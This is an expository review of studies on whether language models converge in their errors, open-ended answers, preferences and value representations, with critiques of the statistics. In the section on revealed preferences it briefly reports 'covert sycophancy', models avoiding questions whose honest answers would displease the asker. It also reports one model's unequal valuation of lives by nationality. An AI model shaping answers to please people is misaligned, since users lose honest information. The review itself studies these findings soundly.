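Comparing deployed models can show how much they agree when each developer chooses its own data and methods. It cannot isolate the effect of architecture, because the models' training differs too.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly must give the same answer to at least 80% of the questions, however different the models are. Agreement on wrong answers is more informative, because most questions have several wrong answers and accuracy alone does not make two models choose the same one.

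*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. Suppose two models both miss 20 four-option questions and pick the same wrong option on 12 of them. Their score is 12/20, or 0.6. If each had picked a wrong option at random, they would have matched on about a third of the questions.

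The researchers used models' published answers from two leaderboards that test academic and professional knowledge. Most questions on the Hugging Face leaderboard have ten options, so models are much less likely to agree by chance there than on the other leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement by chance | Average agreement when both err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 0.127 | 0.423 |
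| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 0.333 | 0.600 |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On HELM, the fitted regression predicts an agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, making both models one standard deviation more accurate raises the predicted agreement only from 0.40 to 0.45. Sharing a developer adds 0.02 on HELM and 0.07 on Hugging Face.

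Sharing a "base architecture" added 0.08 on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard that recorded it. This doesn't isolate the effect of design, because two models with the same base architecture may also share pretrained weights. Many of the models there were made by individuals tuning someone else's model.

Even models from different developers may not be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models.

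### A measure that uses probabilities

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for chance in a different way. Their measure, CAPA, uses the probability that a model gives to every option. The observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with m options, the agreement expected from two independent models is

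expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The score is then

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If both models give the correct option a probability of 0.7 on average and there are four options, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 would then give a CAPA of (0.64 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.25.

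The researchers measured CAPA for 130 models on two broad tests, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both tests, CAPA rose with accuracy. It rose more steeply among instruction-tuned models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data.

CAPA also depends on the models' confidence. Suppose two identical models are right half the time and always give their top answer a probability of 0.7 and the other three options 0.1 each. Their CAPA is only 0.33, while fully confident copies would score 1. If better models are also more confident, that alone could produce a rising trend. But Goel and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only each model's top answer, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

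### The check with Mamba

The same study includes a small test of architecture. It compared a seven-billion-parameter Falcon Mamba model with a Falcon transformer of the same size, and compared both with Llama and Mistral transformers. The table gives the CAPA scores.

| Pair | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.017 | 0.067 |
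| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.011 | 0.058 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.042 | 0.173 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.024 | 0.158 |

Goel and colleagues emphasise that the Mamba model resembled the Falcon transformer more than it resembled Llama or Mistral. They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and tuning, and that switching to a design like Mamba may not be enough to make models' errors more diverse.

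The table also gives some support to the opposite conclusion, that changing the architecture adds diversity. In all four comparisons, the Mamba model was less than half as similar to Llama or Mistral as the Falcon transformer was.

Neither conclusion is secure, because the check involves only one Mamba model and its instruction-tuned version. The researchers chose Llama and Mistral models whose accuracy was within 5% of Mamba's, but do not report a similar match for the Falcon transformer. If that transformer was more accurate or more confident, it could have scored higher with Llama for that reason alone.

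### Hard questions and tempting answers

Both measures of chance ignore differences between questions. Suppose half of a test is easy, so that every model has a 90% chance of being right, and the other half is hard, with a 10% chance. Two models that answer independently will each be right half the time overall. A baseline that uses only their accuracy predicts they will both be right or both be wrong on 50% of questions, but the true figure is 82%.

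Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of leaderboard data with a statistical model from educational testing that gives each item its own difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the statistical model can also account for a wrong option that is chosen especially often. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

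Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder, because CAPA was nearly constant from easy to hard questions. But sorting questions by difficulty does not account for tempting wrong options, so the newer analysis is more thorough.

Adjusting for question difficulty may also remove too much agreement. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI models alone, those models seemed to have almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared as models from other developers were added. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the statistics cannot distinguish it from a hard question. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right for HELM. For the same reason, these data do not show whether models choose the same wrong answer because it would tempt anyone or because they learned from the same mistaken text.

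Correlations between numerical errors can also mislead when the errors are measured against the same outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. If two models picked forecasts independently and at random between 0.3 and 0.7, and half of the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.95. The reported correlations are therefore poor evidence that the models reason alike.

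Rough numerical estimates give better evidence. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared up to 15 models on four sets of estimation questions. Even after adjusting for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true answer, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.40 to 0.69. Errors were not distinguishably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

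*Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' records of right and wrong answers was 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. Question difficulty probably raises both figures, but it is less likely to explain the gap between them, since all the models answered the same questions.

### Errors inside the models

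Models might give the same wrong answer because developers taught them similar habits of answering, even if their internal representations of the truth differ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined this with 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims from five datasets were true. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true.

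They focused on false claims that two models both accept. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

Replacing the models' answers with probes lowered this rate from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Almost all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for answers, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.03 to 0.10. With another type of probe, errors were clearly more correlated than with answers.

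Shared habits of answering therefore don't seem to explain most of the shared error. But the comparison is imperfect, because the researchers trained the probes on labelled claims and gave the models no such training. Training two probes on the same claims could also make their errors more alike. Training each probe on separate claims lowered the correlation by 0.04 for the second type and barely changed it for the first.

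Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between errors for the first type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26. The practical effect is smaller than this drop might suggest. If two probes each accept 20% of false claims, the formula predicts that both will accept 9.8% of them when the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% when it is 0.26. In the experiment, the share accepted by both fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type of probe it did not fall.

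### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, where 1 is the maximum.

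Among the 25 models that the paper examines in detail, responses from two different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Some models even used the same phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Responses to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

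Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed the responses of 43 of these models and object that the random pairs are an easy baseline to exceed. Each random pair combines responses to different requests, so even people answering the same request independently would easily produce more similar responses. Jiang and colleagues themselves call the random pairs only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that express different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between models in the original study.

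The effect is smaller against this stricter baseline, but it remains. In the original study, 61.2% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas (20% to 32%). However, the 61.2% comes from a test of how often a single model repeats itself, so it is weaker evidence that different models agree.

The reanalysis also found that "two groups" is an inaccurate description of the metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Each of the 43 models contributed 50 responses, so at most four could have avoided the river entirely, which in one respect is stronger convergence than the original description suggests.

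However, time was an unusually favourable example for finding similar answers, because it was among the least diverse of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that had accurately learned common human metaphors might make the comparison just as often. Neither study measured how often people would make it when given the same request.

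The wording of the request also affects how often models give the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for something more original, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, although more responses could not be classified.

### Judgements with no correct answer

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance, a task with no correct answer. They compared each model's top fifth with a human baseline of passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes.

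Readers and models both tend to choose sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that those tendencies alone would produce. The remaining overlap was 9.3% of the chosen sentences for the median pair of models and 4.0% for two readers. It rose from 5.6% for pairs of models from 2024 to 17.8% for pairs from 2026. The smallest models agreed with each other about as much as readers did.

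GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, which come from rival developers, reached 20.3%. In a typical document, each model picked 14 of 70 sentences. The two models had about nine picks in common, while two readers had about four.

Part of this gap comes from the method. All the models had the same instructions, but the readers had none. The researchers also used each model's highest-ranked sentences but a random sample of each reader's highlights. Treating the models like the readers halved the gap between this pair of models and the readers.

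Ranking sentences is closer to expressing a preference than answering an exam question is, but the prompt tells the models to judge importance. Two models can apply that standard in the same way and still choose differently when given none.

Shared factual errors are weaker evidence of shared preferences. Suppose two models both wrongly believe that a new road would make a town quieter, and describe the plan in almost the same words. One might still favour the road because it would save drivers time, while the other might oppose it because it would destroy a wood.

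Shared errors can also make preferences look more alike than they are. If one of the two models bases its choice on the residents' sleep and the other on house prices, the mistaken belief about noise could lead both to choose the road. If that belief were corrected, only one of them might still choose it.

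## Preferences measured across deployed models

Several groups have given many deployed models the same choices and compared their preferences. The models differ in architecture, size, pretraining data and later tuning. Agreement therefore shows that models can reach similar preferences without identical training, but disagreement could come from any of these differences.

### Similar utilities over 500 outcomes

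Mazeika and colleagues had 18 open-weight and five proprietary models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. To avoid asking about all 124,750 possible pairs, the researchers selected those that seemed most informative. They then fitted the Thurstone model to each model's answers to estimate its average utility for each outcome.

They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. More capable models, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU, had more similar utilities. They also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score, and found that the spread in their utilities shrank as capability rose. Most models clustered closely on 150 proposals for US policy.

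Mazeika and colleagues call this trend utility convergence. They suggest that overlapping pretraining data drives it, by analogy with the convergence of representations. Their design does not test this explanation against shared post-training, which is a serious alternative. Developers reward similar qualities in their assistants, use some of the same public datasets and sometimes train on other models' answers. In *Value Drifts*, most of the change in models' stances came during supervised fine-tuning. Testing the models before post-training would help separate the two explanations, but pretrained models may choose the first option, as they did in the experiment on American survey questions.

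Noise could also explain part of the trend. Smaller models were less decisive and made more circular choices, which fell below 1% in the largest models. Random error in the fitted utilities lowers the correlation between two models:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of the variation in each model's utilities that reflect stable preferences. (Correlation equals cosine similarity when the utilities average zero.) Suppose two small models have a true correlation of 0.8, and so do two large ones. If r is 0.5 for the small models and 0.95 for the large ones, the measured correlations will be 0.40 and 0.76. The measured similarity nearly doubles, although the large models agree no more than the small ones. Fitting each model's utilities twice, from separate halves of its choices, would give an estimate of r and allow a correction.

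### High similarity with opposite first choices

A real rise in overall similarity does not mean that every disagreement shrinks. The table gives invented utilities for six options in two small models and two large ones.

| Model | Utilities of the six options | Cosine similarity of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Small A | 2.5, 2.5, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 0.38 |
| Small B | 2.5, 2.5, −3, −2, −1, 1 | 0.38 |
| Large A | 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 0.96 |
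| Large B | 2, 3, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 0.96 |

For the large models, the dot product is 27 and each list has a squared length of 28, so the cosine is 27/28, or 0.96. They agree about 14 of the 15 pairs of options but have opposite first choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Large A picks the first option over the second 73% of the time, and Large B does so 27% of the time. Both small models are indifferent between those two options, so only the large models disagree about them. The overall similarity is still higher for the large models because they agree about the other four options.

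With 500 outcomes, a single disagreement has even less effect. Two models with identical utilities, except that they swap two outcomes three standard deviations apart, still have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Utility convergence is therefore compatible with the gap over "love" and "freedom" that grew with model size. Two models with a high similarity would probably agree about most pairs of outcomes with very different utilities, but they could still disagree about any particular choice.

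### Choosing tasks and then doing them

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers and required each model to start on whatever it chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions of nine types from Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. They created the leisure questions by letting models write freely, then having a language model invent questions that would prompt similar writing.

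The leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by a wide margin, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models tended to avoid requests for ethical judgements and product recommendations. In another experiment, the models chose among 180 work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. They generally preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and ranked real estate lowest.

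The researchers calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The table gives the median over the 190 pairs.

| What the models ranked | Number of items | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 10 | 0.79 |
| Individual questions | 200 | 0.63 |
| Sectors of the economy | 9 | 0.53 |
| Individual work tasks | 180 | 0.46 |

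Models' preferences agreed more on broad categories than on single items, and more on questions than on jobs. Averaging over a category removes some noise, so noise alone may explain the lower agreement on single items.

Position bias could also have lowered the agreement about jobs. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever work task was listed first so strongly that the second would have needed a 964-point Elo lead to be chosen half the time. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this bias, but when a model nearly always picks the first task, its choices are weak evidence of which tasks it prefers. Models that reason before answering had much weaker position biases.

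Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. On the work tasks, models tended to agree with others of similar capability. If weak models differed from strong ones only by being noisier, weak models should have agreed least with each other. Some preferences may also change with capability or with newer training methods.

The models also shared an aversion to unwelcome truths, which the researchers call covert sycophancy. A question whose honest answer was likely to displease the person asking scored about 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar question, which means the models would choose the similar question about 86% of the time.

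Each model wrote 20 essays on any subject, and another language model labelled 336 of the 400 essays (84%) "contemplative". But when the models had a terminal and web access and were free to do anything, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

This contrast is less clear than it sounds, because a label for tone is much coarser than a description of an activity. The most common essay topic, memory, was the subject of only 38 of the 400 essays, so the essays were less uniform in subject than in tone. Some weaker models also got confused by the tools and stopped early, which reflects a lack of skill more than a difference in preference.

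Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. For example, models avoided long versions of tedious tasks more than long versions of creative ones, although developers want assistants that will do tedious work. This is some evidence that developers didn't train the preferences deliberately, but post-training could still have produced them by accident. The study included no pretrained models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training caused the preferences.

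### Near-perfect agreement in everyday dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. The researchers tested ten models from American and Chinese companies. They collected 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and had two language models write responses, each expressing one of ten values such as security, benevolence or power. This produced 15,000 questions with four options. The researchers then counted how often each model chose each value. For every pair of models, the correlation between these counts was between 0.99 and 1.00.

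The models also completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Correlations between models were above 0.85, except for those involving Gemini, which averaged 0.70. The "divergent action" in the paper's subtitle refers to the gap between a model's stated values and its choices, rather than a gap between models. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. By the stricter definition of revealed preferences, both the questionnaire and the choices measure stated preferences.

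Models can give different answers and still have a correlation near 1, because the correlation compares only ten totals. Two models could choose benevolence equally often but in different dilemmas. The options may also have made some values look more sensible than others. In the paper's example, a parent can propose a meeting with an ex-partner to clarify an agreement, or use their position to insist on being consulted. The average choices of 47 people had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average, which suggests that many of the options appealed to both people and models.

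Individual people differed far more, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98, but each person answered only about 107 of the dilemma questions. If someone would choose a value 10% of the time in the long run, chance alone would typically move their score by about three percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model that answers 15,000 questions. This sampling error makes people look more different from each other than they are, so the comparison exaggerates how unusual the models' agreement is.

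### Shared caution and different investments

Models can agree about what is good and still choose differently when they have to trade one good thing for another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. They assumed that a model values an investment at

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

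where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. All 12 models were risk averse, but by different amounts, which varied between developers.

One of the paper's example questions shows why the amount matters. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while option B has 12% and 20%. Suppose one model has a β of 0.01 and another has 0.02.

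| Risk aversion | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.01 | 3.75 | 6.56 | B |
| β = 0.02 | 2.50 | 1.12 | A |

Both models prefer higher returns and lower risk, yet they choose different investments. A survey that tested only whether models prefer less risk at the same return would show complete agreement. In the experiment, all 12 models consistently favoured an investment with both a higher return and lower risk.

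The strength of these preferences was less stable than their order. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, which should not happen under the standard formula. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so they might choose differently if they reasoned first. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open-weight model to a chosen level of risk aversion. Differences in post-training could therefore produce the differences between developers' models, although the experiment does not show that they did.

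*Do LLMs have stable preferences* found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between two tasks at a time from a set of 12. Each task's fitted rating had the same sign in both models, but the sizes sometimes differed greatly.

### Disagreement about where a traveller would go

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found much less agreement when there were hundreds of plausible options. They gave nine open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families a description of a traveller and asked for the probability that the traveller would choose each of 300 US airports as a destination. They also tested choices of restaurants and household products.

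The paper reports little agreement between families. Its most detailed figures compare three sizes of Llama across 20 traveller descriptions. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models shared, on average, at most about one of their five most likely destinations, and gave the same top destination for only 30% of the travellers. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models gave the same top destination for 5%. Repeated answers from the same model were much more alike, so sampling noise does not explain the disagreement.

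The researchers also measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and rises as they overlap less. It was 0.36 to 0.50 between the Llama sizes. Changing the traveller's age within one model produced a divergence of 0.33, so the choice between the two largest models mattered about as much as the traveller's age. The Qwen and Mistral models seemed to agree more across sizes, with divergences of 0.14 to 0.28, but those figures come from a single prompt, and the Llama figures on a comparable prompt were 0.17 to 0.33.

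These results are only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences, because the models were predicting what someone else would choose. Many airports are about equally plausible, so small differences in probability can change the top five. Still, the results show that convergence is limited, since models in one family can disagree about fine-grained choices even though they share much of their training recipe. A model that stands in for a customer could therefore give quite different answers from a larger model in the same family.

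### Preferences that change with the task

A comparison of two models may also depend on the context in which researchers question them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 outcomes similar to those in the utility convergence study. They asked for each choice either on its own or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. Models could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

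About 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of these five contexts. The ratio of two outcomes' utilities also changed. For the median pair, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

The overall order was much more stable. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96, and outcomes moved by an average of 2.5 places out of 50. This supports the broad finding of utility convergence, since saving lives still ranked above receiving money, and receiving money ranked above going into debt. Rankings within a category were less reliable, especially for human lives.

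Precise exchange rates are even more sensitive to context than rankings are, because a small change in utility can greatly change an exchange rate while leaving the ranking intact. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They assumed that the utility of saving N lives is a × log N + b, with a and b fitted for each country. If context shifts the utility of one side by Δ, the number of lives that balances the trade changes by a factor of exp(Δ/a). If a is 0.5, a shift of 0.5 changes the exchange rate by a factor of 2.7.

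Context can shift different models' preferences in the same direction, so it does not necessarily make the models less alike. In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues had the same five models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes". The models differed in how much they favoured richer or poorer countries. But relative to its own average, each model favoured the Global South more when writing a video script and the Global North more when the question had no surrounding task. A question with no surrounding task is only one context among many, so comparing models only on such questions could misrepresent how much they agree.

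Models' choices in economic games also depend on how the game is presented. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models preferred to divide money equally, but hiding the social nature of the game moved them towards maximising their own payoff. Models that agree on fairness in one version of a game may not agree in another.

### One ordering or several

Comparing models' utilities assumes that each model has a single preference ordering, with random noise in its choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models repeatedly compared 50 jokes, 50 cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 characters from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice.

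If every option's utility has the same kind of independent noise, choices must follow a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that usually picks x over y and y over z must pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models' choices broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every combination of model and task.

This objection to utility convergence is weaker than it first appears, because Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own amount of noise. If x, y and z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5 and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5, the Thurstone model predicts that x beats y 84% of the time and y beats z 57% of the time, but x beats z only 69% of the time. A single preference order can therefore break the rule if one option is much noisier than the others.

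However, unequal noise can't explain actual cycles. The model GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of consistent orders can produce such a cycle. If a model follows each of the orders x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y a third of the time, it will pick x over y, y over z, and z over x two thirds of the time each.

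Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five orders and found that they often predicted unseen choices better than a single order did. The number needed varied widely. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective number of 4.9. The 4.9 figure is less reliable because the method was less accurate on simulated data with five orders.

A model's average ranking is harder to interpret when the model mixes several preference orders. Suppose two models mix the same two orders, one that puts love first and one that puts freedom first. If the first model follows the love order 60% of the time and the second follows it 40% of the time, the first will usually choose love and the second freedom. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models with dissimilar average rankings but some similar component orders, and other pairs with the reverse pattern.

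Needing several rankings to explain a model's comparisons does not always mean the model has several sets of values. Some models also needed more than one ranking for their comparisons of city populations, probably because of confusion. Denver was third among the 50 cities in some of DeepSeek-R1's rankings and 41st in another.

The study also found that the average Moral Machine rankings of Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of only 0.06. The two models differ in generation, size and training, but they come from the same developer, so a shared developer does not guarantee shared moral preferences. This does not contradict the result of Mazeika and colleagues, who found convergence mainly among more capable models.

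### Utilities that do not work as incentives

A model's choices between outcomes may also be weak evidence of what it will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of unseen choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. For each task, a model wrote one version for an outcome it ranked high and another for an outcome it ranked low.

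Three language models judged which version was better without seeing the promised outcome. The researchers compared other prompt changes in the same way. A change with no effect would give a win rate of about 50%.

| Change to the prompt | Win rate of the changed version |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
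| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could produce better or worse work, and the judges could tell the difference, but promising a preferred outcome did not reliably change the quality. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays changed this result.

One reply is that a preference, defined as a disposition to choose, doesn't have to affect effort. A conscientious translator may prefer one charity to another but translate equally well whichever one receives the fee. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor was real. Doubt alone can't explain the result, because the same kind of promise lowered the quality of the work when the outcome was harmful. However, training to refuse harmful requests might have caused that drop.

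Fitted utilities predict some behaviour outside paired choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Similar utilities are therefore better evidence that two models will choose or recommend similar things than that they will put effort into the same goals.

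## Whether value-related representations converge as much as perceptual ones

Most of the evidence for convergent representations comes from captioned pictures and test problems. Models' representations of cruelty might converge less than their representations of cars, because cruelty has no characteristic appearance and people disagree about what counts as cruel. In that case, the evidence from pictures would be a poor guide to whether representations of values converge. But representations of cruelty might converge just as much, because people write a lot about both cruelty and cars.

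Representing a value is also different from holding a preference. A model that writes dialogue for both a bully and the friend who comforts the victim has to tell cruelty from kindness, regardless of which it would choose itself.

### Probes and concept vectors

Researchers look for value-related representations mainly with linear probes and concept vectors. A linear probe predicts a property of a text from the activations x that the text produces in a model:

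score = w · x + b.

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that, for example, kind actions score above zero and cruel ones below. A concept vector is a difference between two averages, like the vectors that Paulo and colleagues used to steer Mamba:

v = average(x for kindness) − average(x for cruelty).

Both w and v are directions in activation space. A model may not use the information a probe finds, so researchers also steer along these directions and check whether the model's output changes.

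To compare two models, researchers calculate the cosine between every pair of concept vectors within each model, then correlate the two resulting tables. The correlation is high if, for instance, kindness is close to generosity and far from efficiency in both models.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would apply the same measure, in the same models and layers, to a set of value-related concepts and a set of perceptual ones. The value-related set might include pairs such as kind/cruel and fair/unfair, and the perceptual set pairs such as red/green and loud/quiet. A language model learns about colors and sounds only from how people write about them. The sets should be the same size, and the concepts in each pair should be equally easy to tell apart by word choice alone in both sets.

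Each set also needs its own chance level, estimated from shuffled pairings and from untrained networks that process the same texts. It needs an upper limit too, estimated from how closely vectors for the same value agree within one model. If two vectors for kindness, calculated from separate texts in the same model, have a cosine of only 0.5, low agreement between models might just be noise.

No study seems to meet all of these conditions. Lan, Torr and colleagues come closest in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They paired sparse-autoencoder features from two models by how strongly their activity correlated, as in the comparison of Mamba and Pythia. They sorted the features into topics by keyword (for example, "rage" marks an emotion) and measured how similarly the two models arranged each topic's features.

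The measure, SVCCA, finds the linear combinations of each model's feature directions that correlate most strongly with the other model's, then averages those correlations. Shuffling the pairs gives the chance level. The table shows results for one pair of middle layers from two sizes of Pythia, and one pair from the two-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2.

| Topic | Pythia: features | Pythia: score (chance) | Gemma: features | Gemma: score (chance) |
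|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |

Emotions ranked first in Pythia and second in Gemma. Nature, the topic closest to perception, ranked last in Gemma and tied for last in Pythia. Smaller topics score higher by chance, but rescaling the scores so that chance is zero doesn't change either ranking.

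This is the best direct evidence that value-related concepts converge at least as much as others, but it is weak. Emotions are only loosely related to values, and the emotion scores rest on a few dozen features. Lan and colleagues also kept only feature pairs that shared a strongly activating word, typically about a fifth of the total, so the scores describe features that already matched fairly well. Each comparison is between models from the same developer. SVCCA is also lenient, since it would give a perfect score to the two toy networks that stretched correctness and detail differently and learned opposite preferences.

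### A map of 1,036 concepts

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison across model families in *From Stories to Features*. They had two language models write roughly two million short stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as comforting and tormenting, or correct code and code with errors. Each story has a counterpart with the same characters and setting that expresses the opposite concept. They used 1,000 stories for each side of a pair to calculate concept vectors in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

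For each concept, they listed its cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts and correlated the lists between models. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and 90% of the concepts were above about 0.967. Dispositions such as setting boundaries and active listening exceeded 0.994. Procedural concepts had the lowest correlations, with 0.868 for finding an exact closed-form solution and 0.896 for working backward from the goal.

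The similarity between the models extends beyond which concepts are good and which are bad. The main direction in each model, which separates earning trust from breaking it, for example, accounts for 23% to 25% of the concept vectors' total squared length. The next five directions also match between models and include order against chaos, authenticity, and willingness to admit uncertainty. The correlation between models was 0.93 to 0.99 for each of these six directions.

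Averaging may explain why the correlation of 0.987 is slightly higher than the 0.94 to 0.98 that Koepke and colleagues found between language models' rankings of the distances between detailed image captions. Each concept vector averages over 1,000 stories per side, whereas the captions were single items. Suppose that half of the variation in how a model represents a story is common to all models, and the other half is peculiar to the model and changes from story to story. Two models' representations of single stories would have a correlation of 0.5, but their averages over 1,000 stories would have a correlation of 0.999.

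The wording of the stories could also produce some of the agreement. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. For the median concept, a simple classifier that uses only word counts ranks a story from one side above a story from the other 98.6% of the time. All three models processed the same stories, so even untrained networks might arrange the concepts similarly.

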